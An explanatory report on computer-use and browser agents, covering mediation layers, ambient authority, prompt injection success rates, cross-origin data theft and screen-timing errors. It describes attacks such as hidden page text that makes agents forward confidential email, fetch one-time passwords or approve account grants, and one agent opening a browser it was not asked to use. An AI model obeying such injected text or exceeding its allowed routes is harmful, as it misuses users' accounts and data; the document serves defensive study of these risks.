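# Computer-use agents: checking and verifying what AI does through browsers and remote desktops

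## What is a computer-use agent, and what is a mediation layer?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface. It receives a picture or a description of the screen and issues clicks and keystrokes. A browser agent is a computer-use agent confined to a web browser. *JARVIS or Ultron?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the safety literature on these systems, lists ordering products, making reservations and filling out forms as typical tasks. Because the agent works through screens made for people, it can use almost any program without the program's maker having to prepare for it. It is also hard to check, because a click alone carries very little information about its effect. A mediation layer is software between the agent and the system it operates that can allow, block, change, delay or log each action.

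### One turn of the loop

Suppose a user who is logged in to an online shop asks an agent to buy a kettle for under $50. After a few steps, the browser shows the page of a $39 kettle. The program that runs the agent captures the screen and sends the image to the model, along with the user's request and some record of the steps so far. The model chooses an action, such as pressing "Add to basket". The next step, called grounding, turns that action into a concrete command, such as a click 1,412 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 630 from the top. The program executes the click and captures the screen again so that the model can check whether the basket now holds a kettle. The cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the program reaches its step limit. The recorded sequence of screens and actions is called the run's trajectory.

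Grounding fails less often than it used to. OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating the right control in screenshots of professional software, up from 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model still misses about one time in fourteen on this test, and a missed click may land on a neighbouring button.

A screenshot is the most general form of observation, because it works with any graphical program. It shows only what a person would see, so it leaves out the address behind a link and anything further down the page. In a browser, the agent can also read the Document Object Model (DOM), the tree of elements that the browser builds from a page's code. The DOM gives the exact label of the Buy button and often its destination, but it can be very long, and it includes text that the page hides from human readers. The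 accessibility tree is a shorter description that browsers and operating systems produce for the screen readers that blind people use. It lists each control's role and name ("button, Add to basket"), and its quality depends on how carefully the developer labelled the controls.

To act, a browser agent usually sends automation commands through an interface meant for programs, and these commands can name a page element directly. An agent that controls a whole desktop sends the operating system artificial mouse and keyboard events, which go to whichever window is in front. If the desktop is on another machine, the events travel over a remote-desktop link and the agent receives a stream of pictures, often without a DOM or accessibility tree. Many agents can also bypass the graphical interface. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a system for long desktop tasks that combines clicking, typing,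 dragging and hotkeys with a component that runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) on the same machine.

How much a program can check about a command depends on the command's form. A program that receives the named call place_order("kettle", 39) can compare the price with the $50 limit before passing the call on. The command click(1412, 630) contains only two numbers, and their meaning depends entirely on what the screen showed at that moment. This mismatch between a rule about meaning and the clicks it must govern is called the semantic gap. Some software does offer named calls, commonly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of making such calls available to a model. *OSWorld-MCP Benchmark Leaderboard* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that can choose between MCP tools and the graphical interface. But most shops don't offer agents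 a place_order call. Even where one exists, the check is reliable only if the shop's program charges the price in the call. If the shop adds $15 for delivery afterwards, the check has approved a price of $39 for an order that totals $54.

### Where the agent runs

The sessions, files and accounts already open to an agent determine how much damage a wrong action can do. Security engineers call the power that a program inherits from these its ambient authority.

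| Place | What the agent can reach | The kettle order |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own logged-in browser | Every signed-in site, browsing history, often saved passwords | The shop account and saved card are ready, and so are the user's email and bank |
| An extension in that browser | The same sessions, within the permissions the user grants | As above, unless the user limits the extension to the shop |
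| A clean browser with no saved logins | Public pages, plus accounts the user signs in to for the task | The agent can compare prices at once, but needs a sign-in to buy |
| A virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) | The files, programs and network connection inside it, plus any folders its owner shares | A bad download stays inside, but an order is as real as any other |
| A cloud PC (a whole desktop on a provider's servers) | That desktop, often with an employer's accounts and shared drives | The purchase may go through a work account |

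OpenAI's Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in, shows how quickly ambient authority builds up. OpenAI's launch post invited new users to import their bookmarks, saved passwords and browsing history from their old browser. Privacy Guides' *OpenAI's AI Atlas Browser Discontinued After Less Than a Year* (2026) quotes a promise from the Atlas website that "all automation happens locally in your browser". That describes where the clicks happened, but the model ran on OpenAI's servers, so page content still had to travel there. And because the clicks happened in the user's browser, they carried the user's logins.

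Isolation helps with some of this, because the user can delete a virtual machine after a bad run without harming their own files. But the shop account is outside the machine, so an order for four kettles still stands after the machine is deleted. Each sign-in also gives the agent back some authority. A website recognises a signed-in user by a session cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with each visit, and a program that holds the cookie can often act as the user without knowing the password. When OpenAI later closed Atlas, it told users to treat cookie and session files as sensitive data.

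### Requests, origins and routes

Pressing "Buy" affects the shop only once the browser sends an HTTP request, a message that asks a server for a page or submits data to it. Browsers separate websites by origin, the combination of scheme, host and port in an address. Under the same-origin policy, a script from one origin generally cannot read data belonging to another. The policy restricts code inside web pages, but a user can still read an email in one tab and type its contents into another, and so can an agent that operates the browser as a user would.

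That freedom becomes dangerous when the agent reads untrusted content. Untrusted content is anything on the screen that someone other than the user or the application's developer could have written, such as a customer review under the kettle. Prompt injection is text or images in content the agent reads that the model treats as instructions. (Chen and colleagues call this the indirect form, and use "direct" for commands in the user's own prompt.) If the model follows instructions in the review, it does so with the user's access to every open account.

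The trusted computing base is the set of components that must all work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. For example, if only the model's judgment enforces the guarantee "no order above $50", the model is in the trusted computing base, and anyone who can sway the model can break the guarantee. A separate program that refuses orders above $50 can remove the model from the trusted computing base, provided that the agent cannot bypass the program. Complete mediation is the principle that every route to a protected effect must go through a check.

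Agents find routes that their owners did not expect. Simon Willison, a software developer, gave Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code a screenshot of a stray scrollbar and asked it to find the cause. When he came back a few minutes later, he saw his machine open a window in regular Firefox and go to the relevant dialog, although he had not told the agent to use browser automation. A layer that monitored only an official browser tool would have missed this, just as one that monitored only clicks would miss the shell commands in *LongHorizon-Harness*.

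### Before, during and after an action

Chen and colleagues sort defences for these agents into fourteen classes. One class, "environmental constraints", covers mechanisms that limit or mediate how the agent interacts with its surroundings. Another, output monitoring, covers continuous evaluation of what the agent produces. A mediation layer may do either, and it can work at three moments.

Before the action, the layer can read the basket total, compare it with $50, and let the click through, refuse it or ask the user. During the action, after the click but before the shop has the order, it can hold the outgoing request and release it only if the contents match. It can also halt a run partway through. After the action, it can read the order confirmation, write a log entry and cancel a wrong order. An early check relies on a prediction of what the click will do, while a late one can use the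 actual outcome. Although a shop will usually cancel an order for a kettle, some outcomes can't be undone, such as an email that has reached a stranger.

Current products combine these. OpenAI says that Codex, its agent for coding and computer work, has an auto-review step that can deny an action. It also describes classifiers that examine the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised. ChatGPT or Codex may then ask the user to review the action before the paused task continues, but for developers who use the model through the API, the task stops.

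The company's launch figures give some idea of how much such a layer helps. On its internal safety benchmark for computer use, where lower is better, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0% without auto-review and 4.3% with it. GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4% and 1.8%. The check removed about four-fifths of the bad outcomes for the older model and a quarter for the newer one. The errors that remain after better training may also be the hardest for a reviewer to recognise, although at rates this low, chance could explain much of the difference.

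### From the first products to late 2026

Anthropic released computer use as a public beta for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. That December, Google DeepMind showed Project Mariner, a research prototype that worked as a Chrome extension. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, which controlled a browser on OpenAI's own servers. In October 2025, Google DeepMind offered developers a specialised computer-use model (*Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model*, 2025), and OpenAI launched its Atlas web browser on 21 October (Axios, *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas*, 2025).

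During 2026 the separate products began to merge into general ones. Google ended Project Mariner in May. In June, *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash* (Quiros, 2026) announced that computer use was now a built-in tool of Google's main Flash model. OpenAI planned to announce the end of Atlas on 9 July and shut it off on 9 August 2026, less than ten months after its launch, according to the company's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. Atlas's functions moved to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. When GPT-6 Astra appeared in September, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman told reporters that computer use was "a particularly important part of what's new" (Fortune, 2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on sale in ChatGPT Work on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. Anthropic sells Claude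 Cowork for the same sort of work, and OpenClaw is an open-source alternative.

The field's two common benchmarks have been WebArena and OSWorld. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published WebArena in 2023. It sets 812 tasks on self-hosted websites, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting site, and scores whether the agent achieved the goal. OSWorld covers whole desktops. The original version, from April 2024, has 369 tasks, according to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* presented a revised version in July 2025.

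LLM Stats' *OSWorld Screenshot-only* gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 14.9% on the original OSWorld benchmark, using only screenshots. People completed about 72% of the tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results to 7 August 2026, lists OpenAI's computer-use-preview model at 31.3% in July 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% a year later, without using the accessibility tree or running code. An agent from the company Intelligence Indeed reached 90.2% with code allowed.

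Scores depend a good deal on the set-up. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* shows 61.3% for OpenAI's Operator on the official leaderboard of Online-Mind2Web, a test on live websites, but 44.3% for OpenAI's model when the company Browserbase measured it through the API.

The tasks in OSWorld are also short, at about 30 steps each. An agent that got each step right 99% of the time, with every slip fatal and independent of the others, would finish 30 steps in 74% of runs (0.99³⁰) and 300 steps in 5%. The sum is crude, since agents can notice and repair a slip, but it suggests why longer work needed its own test. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) sets 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. It scores the final state of the machine against an average of 27 checkpoints per task, and reports both the share of tasks in which an agent passed every checkpoint and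 a partial score for the checkpoints it reached. The leaderboard site Steel.dev has collected results from several sources:

| Agent | Tasks completed in full | Partial score | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The benchmark's authors |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 69.2% | Google, on the tasks that need no internet |
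| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | OpenAI, on the tasks that need no internet |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |

The rows are not strictly comparable, and the ranking at the top could change if they all used the same set-up. The gap between the two columns is large in every row that has both. For a purchase, the stricter column seems the better guide, because an agent that finds the right kettle and checks the price but orders two instead of one would still pass most checkpoints.

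*OSWorld 2.0* attributes most failures to agents losing track of constraints in the request, overlooking messages that arrived partway through, guessing when they should have asked the user, and skipping verification, rather than to poor clicking. Agents used less than 7% of their budget to find and fix their own errors.

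## How does hostile content take over an agent, and how often does it succeed?

Anyone who can post a review, buy an advert or send an email can attempt prompt injection by placing text where the agent's model will read it, without breaking into the user's computer or an online shop's servers. Published success rates for taking over an agent this way range from 0% to above 90%, and much of that variation comes from differences in what the testers counted.

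### How a screen carries instructions

On the page for the $39 kettle, the shop wrote the menus and the Buy button, the seller wrote the description, customers wrote the reviews, and an advertising network filled the box in the margin. On a desktop, a calendar invitation or a chat message may also appear over the browser. A screenshot merges all of this into one grid of pixels. The browser records that the advert came from a different origin, but the screenshot doesn't, so the model has to judge from appearance who wrote which words.

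The model receives the user's request and the contents of the screen as parts of the same input, with no separate channel for commands. Only its training leads it to follow the request and treat the rest as information, which it usually does. An injection succeeds when the model treats text on the screen as a step in its task. For example, it might follow a sentence in a product review because the sentence resembles a notice from the shop.

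Which attacks can reach a model depends on how it observes the page. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a demonstration by the security team at Brave, a browser company, against Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. The team hid instructions in parts of the page that a person wouldn't see but the agent would read. An agent that works only from screenshots would miss most text hidden this way, but it can read words inside a picture, which a filter that scans the page's code may not find.

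In *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) tested attacks that appear both on the screen and in the page's code, so they reach both kinds of agent. They concede that a person would usually spot these attacks easily, but a user who has handed over a task is often not watching. They also describe earlier research in which an algorithm tuned changes to a page's pixels that pushed an agent towards an action the attacker had chosen.

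Anthropic gives two reasons why browsing makes hostile content a bigger problem. Any page, embedded document, advert or script could contain hostile instructions, and an agent in a browser can do many things useful to an attacker, such as filling in forms and downloading files. In the company's example, a user asks the agent to read recent emails and draft replies to meeting requests. One email, apparently from a supplier, contains invisible text telling the agent to forward every message containing the word "confidential" to an outside address before drafting the replies. An agent that obeyed would forward the messages while the user waited for the drafts.

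Content can also mislead an agent without giving it instructions, by making the wrong choice between two legitimate options look right. Researchers call this branch steering, and it needs its own defences.

### What a misled agent can reach

An agent that falls for an injection acts with all of the user's ambient authority, whereas a chatbot only produces a bad answer. If a review under the kettle leads the agent to open the user's email, the browser sends the session cookie with the request and the email provider returns the inbox. The attacker hasn't guessed a password or exploited a bug, and every program has worked normally. Security engineers call a program in the agent's position a confused deputy because it uses one party's authority at the prompting of another.

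In Brave's demonstration, the user asked Comet only to summarise a page. According to *Building Browser Agents*, the hidden instructions caused Comet to take sensitive actions on other sites, including fetching one-time passwords from email and opening banking portals. Many sites send these short codes as a second proof of identity, so anyone who can read one can often complete a sign-in they started elsewhere.

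Cao and colleagues designed their 306 test cases around what an attacker might want. In 63 cases the attacker tries to extract private information, and in 75 the attacker tries to change something without permission, for example by altering a file, running a command or sending a message. In the other 168, the attacker tries to do both. Nearly three-quarters of the cases need access to the whole computer, which a browser agent doesn't have.

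Some attacks have effects that continue after the agent's run ends. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) examines agents whose task only requires them to read. Injected text on the page leads them to a second site, where they approve a consent request that gives one service access to the user's account at another. In a variant, the agent registers a webhook, an address to which a service will automatically send data from then on. Closing the browser doesn't revoke the access or remove the webhook. A user can return an unwanted purchase, but may not notice for months that an unknown application can still read an account.

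A layer that banned approval clicks would stop these attacks, but it would also block a good deal of legitimate work, since people do ask agents to connect services. The experiment accounts for this by including one condition in which the user's task authorises the grant the page requests, and another in which it authorises a grant with different details. A useful defence has to distinguish between these two cases.

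### One agent, many origins

Browsers reinforce the same-origin policy with site isolation. Lee, Keum and colleagues explain that this keeps pages from different origins in separate processes so that a malicious site cannot access another site's data. Neither protection stops an agent from reading one site and typing into another, as a user would.

The security firm Trail of Bits maps the consequences in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026). It divides an agentic browser into four zones that should not trust one another by default:

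- the chat context, which holds the conversation and the agent's working state
- the outside servers that run the model
- the websites the user visits, each of them a zone to itself
- the wider internet

Ordinary work constantly moves data between these zones. To check where to send the kettle, the agent reads the user's address on the shop's site. The address enters the chat context and goes to the model's servers. If a hostile page can influence what the agent does next, the agent may then send the address to a server the user has never heard of.

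In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), of the University of Washington, examined how much of that policy survives in real products. They tested seven in late January and early February 2026: Brave Leo AI, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Microsoft Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode and Comet. They focused on pages that contain a frame, a window within the page that shows content from another site. Under the same-origin policy, the browser keeps the page and the frame apart, but an agent asked to summarise the page may read both. An injection on the outer page can then induce the agent to enter the framed content into a form that goes to the attacker.

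They carried out this theft in full in Atlas's Agent Mode. In Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet, they found the preconditions for it, so a successful injection would be enough. They also found agents that could read masked input such as passwords, and they found preconditions for forging a user's actions on another site and for planting false entries in the agent's memory of past chats.

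A malicious page can steal from a sensitive site in a frame only if the site allows other pages to frame it and its cookies still work inside the frame. Many sites that handle money prevent this. A malicious advert in a frame can also steal from the page around it, and a shop that carries adverts has less control over that.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner attribute much of the difference between products to architecture. The most restrictive browsers give the agent limited information about a page in a fixed format. Most of the least restrictive ones let the agent use the browser much as a person would. Brave, Edge and Firefox were safer as a group, but their agent features were also weaker. Roesner and Kohlbrenner caution particularly against Claude for Chrome because, as a browser extension, it can insert its own code into pages. Gifts from Microsoft, which makes Edge, partly funded the work,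 but the researchers have published the prompts and test pages behind their findings so that others can rerun the tests.

The researchers gave every vendor more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft gave substantive replies. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. The University of Washington announced that Perplexity had also declined, and that Anthropic and Firefox had not responded. (The researchers' own page lists Firefox as both declining and not responding, and omits Perplexity, probably by mistake.) OpenAI's objection is partly reasonable as a way to prioritize reports, since a precondition is not an exploit. But it assumes that the model will keep resisting injections, which was the assumption in question. Where the preconditions hold, an injection that gets past the model can also get past the same-origin policy.

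The security company Zenity Labs demonstrated an attack on browser agents at the Black Hat conference on 5 August 2026. Callahan, reporting for Forkast, writes that the demonstration hijacked Claude in Chrome, Gemini, Comet, Atlas and Copilot in Edge. The user only had to visit a compromised page, without clicking or downloading anything. Callahan describes the consequence as identity theft, since the agent operates across websites on the user's behalf. Some vendors declined to patch their products.

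Roesner and Kohlbrenner had found the preconditions in four of those five products. The fifth, Copilot in Edge, was in their safer group in February, so either it had gained features by August or Zenity found a route that the Washington tests didn't cover. Atlas was a concern only briefly, because OpenAI shut it off four days after the presentation. The refusals to patch are easier to understand if the fault lies in the design. These products are meant to work across websites, and a fix that stopped an agent from carrying data between sites would also stop it from comparing kettles at two shops.

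### What developers report for recent models

A demonstration proves that an injection can take over an agent, but it doesn't measure how often injections succeed. Most of the detailed figures on success rates come from Anthropic, which tests its models before release.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, the model roughly matched or outperformed Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is in some cases more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. It tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards used in its products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

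The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports July results for Opus 5 on a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm that tests AI models. The benchmark has 1,130 distinct attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. A single attempt against Opus 5 had a 0.2% chance of succeeding. Over 15 attempts, the chance rose to 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

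In Anthropic's own browser test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without safeguards and in none of the 129 scenarios with them. The safeguards scan what the model reads for signs of injection, and a separate classifier, which is a mediation layer in the sense used here, reviews risky actions before they take effect. Because the zero result reflects the model and this layer together, a developer who uses the same model without the layer should expect an attack success rate closer to 3.7%.

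Smaller models matter too, because companies use them for cheap, repetitive work. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that the remaining weakness to prompt injection in Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, is mostly in graphical computer use. Most of the tests ran without the safeguards Anthropic uses in production.

OpenAI has published less, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes results the company added to its GPT-5.6 system card. Attacks typed directly into the chat rarely worked, while those arriving through tools and outside content succeeded more often. Outside content is the route that matters for a computer-use agent, because the person typing the request is normally the one at risk.

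In June 2026, VentureBeat compared what four developers had disclosed about prompt injection. Anthropic tested it in four settings (tool use, coding, computer use and the browser) and showed how the success rate grew with repeated attempts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks on connectors, the links between ChatGPT and other services. Meta offered a public benchmark of 97 agent tasks with its open models, and Google had published no injection figure for Gemini 3. Anthropic's numbers were the most unflattering, but it was the only one of the four whose progress in the browser an outsider could follow.

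### Why the rates run from 0% to above 90%

Claude Opus 4.5 came out in late 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a Gray Swan test, a single very strong attack on the model succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Rates for rival models of the time, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, reached as high as 92%.

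Yet when Anthropic launched the same model in its Chrome extension, it reported an attack success rate of 1.4%. That test also gave the attacker 100 attempts in each environment, and the attacker was adaptive, trying and combining many techniques known to work. Anthropic calculated the 1.4% by dividing the number of successes by the number of attacks the model encountered, whereas the 63% appears to be how often at least one of 100 attempts worked.

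These two measures can differ widely. Suppose a tester builds ten web pages and makes 100 attempts on each, and 14 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The success rate per attempt is 1.4%, but if those successes are spread over seven pages, the attack has worked at least once on 70% of the pages. The rate per attempt is the better guide for a user who meets a hostile page once, while the share of pages is better for a company whose attacker can keep trying.

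Safeguards account for another part of the spread. Anthropic ran its browser attacks on four models in three configurations, with between about 2,200 and 3,200 attempts behind each figure:

| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
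| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The original safeguards did little to lower the attack success rate. The improved ones cut it to between a fifth and a seventh of its unprotected level. With them, the weakest model was safer than the best model without them, so the improved safeguards mattered more than the choice of model. A 1.4% rate still means that between 30 and 45 attacks succeeded in the test.

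Safeguards helped less against a persistent attacker on a graphical interface. According to figures VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a single attempt on a graphical system without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the attacker had broken through in 78.6% of cases. Safeguards lowered the latter figure only to 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, the same model resisted all attacks over 200 attempts, even without safeguards. A buyer therefore can't use the coding result to judge how the model would handle a shop's website.

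The kind of attacker matters as much. In *VPI-Bench*, Cao and colleagues used fixed attacks and assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the user or the agent. They built working imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, an email service and Messenger, and placed an attack in each of 306 test pages, as a pop-up advert, an email or a chat message. On some of the sites, the attacks succeeded up to 51% of the time against agents with access to the whole computer, and up to 100% of the time against browser agents.

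These are the worst results among eight agents and five sites, and the agents date from 2025. The number of cases per site is small, from 23 for Messenger to 79 for each of the shopping, travel and news sites. Still, crude attacks written in advance were enough to succeed. Defensive instructions in the agent's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) made almost no difference, and whether the attack appeared early or late in the task made little. Agents were more likely to comply when the malicious request resembled the user's own, so a pop-up that asks a shopping agent to enter payment details in a form is more dangerous than one that asks it to delete a folder.

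An attacker who adapts to a model can succeed more often than one who uses a fixed set of attacks. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a second language model rewrites an injected text into many candidates over several rounds to make the agent carry data from one origin to another. A model trained to recognise last year's attacks may resist nearly every attack in a fixed set and still fail against this kind of search. Anthropic says that human security researchers consistently find more creative attacks than its automated systems do.

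A low success rate can also conceal a weakness in the agent. Cao and colleagues separately record whether the agent attempted the malicious task and whether it completed it, as judged by a vote of three language models. If an agent starts to upload a private file but can't find the right button, that counts as an attempt but not a success. This distinction mattered more when agents were less capable. As they get better at ordinary tasks, they also get better at completing malicious ones, so an old success rate may understate the risk from a more capable model that is equally likely to follow malicious instructions.

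The main results show the effect of the attacker's allowance and of the unit counted:

| Test | Attacker's allowance | What the rate counts | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight agents from 2025, imitation websites | One fixed attack per page | Cases on a single site | Up to 51% (whole computer), up to 100% (browser agents) | Cao and colleagues |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 1, 10 and 100 attempts | At least one success | 4.7%, 33.6%, 63% | The Decoder |
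| Opus 4.5, browser | Adaptive, 100 attempts per environment | Individual attacks | 8.0%, or 1.4% with safeguards | Anthropic |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 attempts | At least one success | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 15 attempts | At least one success | 20.0% | The Space Lab |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 1 and 15 attempts | At least one success | 0.2%, 2.0% | The Space Lab |

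The two Gray Swan tests used different sets of attacks, so the fall in attack success from 33.6% at ten attempts for Opus 4.5 to 2.0% at 15 attempts for Opus 5 reflects both progress and the change of test. The results for Opus 4.8 (5.5%) and Opus 5 (2.0%) can be compared more directly because both models faced the same attacks.

### What a low rate still allows

Attacks may sometimes succeed even if none did in a test. If each attack independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in n attacks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper limit on p at the value where this chance falls to 5%. For 140 attacks, that limit is 2.1%, so a test with no successes is compatible with a true rate of about one in fifty. For the 129 browser scenarios in which Opus 5 with safeguards had no failures, the limit is 2.3%.

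The 3.7% for Opus 5 without safeguards can't be a share of 129 scenarios, since four failures would give 3.1% and five would give 3.9%. It is presumably a share of individual attempts, of which there must have been many more. If so, the zero is stronger evidence than it would be from 129 separate trials, but how much stronger depends on how similar the attempts within each scenario were. The calculated limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test, not to methods that nobody had thought of.

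The second calculation goes the other way, from a small success rate per attack to the risk over many attacks. If each attack succeeds 1.4% of the time, an agent has a 98.6% chance of resisting one attack and a 49% chance (0.986⁵⁰) of resisting 50 independent attacks. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about half. Most web pages contain no attacks, so this doesn't mean that half of users will be hijacked after visiting 50 pages.

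The weak point of the estimate is its assumption that attempts succeed independently, which we can check against the Gray Swan figures for Opus 4.5. If each attempt had succeeded independently at 4.7%, the chance of a breach would have been 38% after ten attempts and over 99% after 100. The observed figures were 33.6% and 63%. Attacks evidently failed almost every time in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others, so repeated attempts on one target raise the chance of a breach less than the formula predicts. The assumption is closer to true for an agent that meets 50 unrelated attacks on 50 different sites, and the estimate of one half seems reasonable in that case.

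An attacker may not need to target anyone more than once. Cao and colleagues point out that someone who knows nothing about the users can spread malicious content widely and wait for agents to find it. If 100,000 agents read the same poisoned review and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying it, about 200 will, so writing the review would still be worth the effort even at the lowest rate in a comparison of models.

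### Whether the problem can be solved

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* presents the absence of successful attacks in 129 scenarios as a possible turning point. It also cites OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. In a post about hardening Atlas, OpenAI described injection as an open challenge for agent security. ITPro reports that after an internal team played the part of attackers, OpenAI's measures included a model trained against attacks and a faster process for finding and fixing flaws. By then, Gartner had advised companies to ban AI browsers.

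Anthropic took a similar position when it launched Opus 4.5, writing that "No browser agent is immune to prompt injection" and calling a 1% attack success rate a meaningful risk. Results have since improved faster than either company's wording suggested. But the reason for caution remains, because the model still receives the user's request and the attacker's text in the same input and has to judge which is which. Better training makes that judgment more reliable, but it doesn't give software a rule to enforce.

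*Building Browser Agents* argues that detection-based defences make attacks less likely to succeed but don't eliminate any class of attack, and that even a very small failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email, banking or company systems. The second claim is too strong, since people accept small risks to their bank accounts whenever they pay online, but the acceptable rate does depend on what the agent can reach. In a clean browser signed in only to the shop, a hostile product review might get the agent to buy an unwanted kettle and reveal the user's home address. In the user's everyday browser, the same review and the same failure rate put the user's email account at risk, and an attacker who controls that account can reset the passwords for most of the user's other accounts.

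## What happens if the screen changes between the agent's look and its click?

An agent can press the wrong button even if it resists every injection. The model reasons about a screenshot for several seconds before the program sends the click. If the page changes in that time, the click lands on whatever is there now, which may not be what the model chose.

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, and they first met it in file systems. A privileged program checks that a user may write to the file at a certain path, then opens the file at that path. If someone makes the path point to another file between the two steps, the program opens a file it never checked. One remedy is to open the file first, then do the check and everything else through the open handle, which stays attached to the same file even if the path changes to point elsewhere. Another is to use a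 single system call that checks and acts with no time in between.

A click at given coordinates is also only a name, since it identifies a place on the screen and not a button. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, turn this into an exact condition for browser agents. Let s_c be the state of the page when the agent observes it, s_u the state when the program applies the action, and Bind(a, s) the element or value that action a refers to in state s. The agent is vulnerable when

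s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

The condition holds when the page has changed and the same action now refers to something else. If a new review appears at the bottom of the kettle page, the page has changed but the click still reaches the Buy button, so the condition doesn't hold.

### Three kinds of change

Jiang and colleagues distinguish layout changes, data changes and expiring states. In a layout change, a banner that loads late might push the Buy button down, so the click lands on the banner. In a data change, the kettle's price might rise from $39 to $54 after the agent has read it. The click still reaches the Buy button, but the purchase now exceeds the user's limit. An expiring state might be a one-time sign-in code that lapses before the agent submits it. If the agent always takes longer than the code lasts, it can't sign in by retrying.

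The formal condition fits layout changes best. It covers the kettle's price only if we count the price as part of what "Buy" refers to. It fits the expired code awkwardly, because the same code goes into the same field and only the server's response differs. A defence that only checks that the click will hit the right button would miss both the price change and the expired code.

All of these changes can happen without an attacker. On the Forbes homepage, Jiang and colleagues observed an advert that loads shortly after the page and covers part of the area an agent would click to continue reading. A click on the covered part opens the advertiser's page instead. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) attributes 26.3% of the failures it examined to screen evidence that was nonexistent, stale or not tied to the live target, but this figure combines all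 three causes.

In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) classed 17.4% of one agent's steps on ordinary desktop tasks as stale. They inferred staleness from screen changes, so the figure is probably well above the share of clicks that went wrong. On the same tasks, their monitoring software interrupted the agent's reasoning about once every two tasks and cancelled a finished action only about three times per hundred tasks.

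### Ten agents on changing pages

Jiang and colleagues built a benchmark called DynWeb to test agents under controlled conditions. It has nine synthetic pages that change on a fixed schedule and five cases on live websites, each with an instruction and a rule for judging the outcome. On one synthetic page, the agent must buy a plane ticket only if it costs no more than $600, and the price rises from $500 to $700 while the page is open. The live cases use rotating promotions on eBay and Amazon, changing prices on Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, and a Google Sheets document that several people edit at once.

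The researchers ran ten open-source agents. The table shows in how many cases the change caused an error.

| Agents | Layout | Data | Expiring state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E, WebVoyager, Browser-Use | 0 of 5 | 7 of 7 | 2 of 2 |
| Anthropic's computer-use demo, OpenAI's sample app, Cua, UI-TARS-desktop, Bytebot, Agent-S, Midscene | 5 of 5 | 7 of 7 | 2 of 2 |

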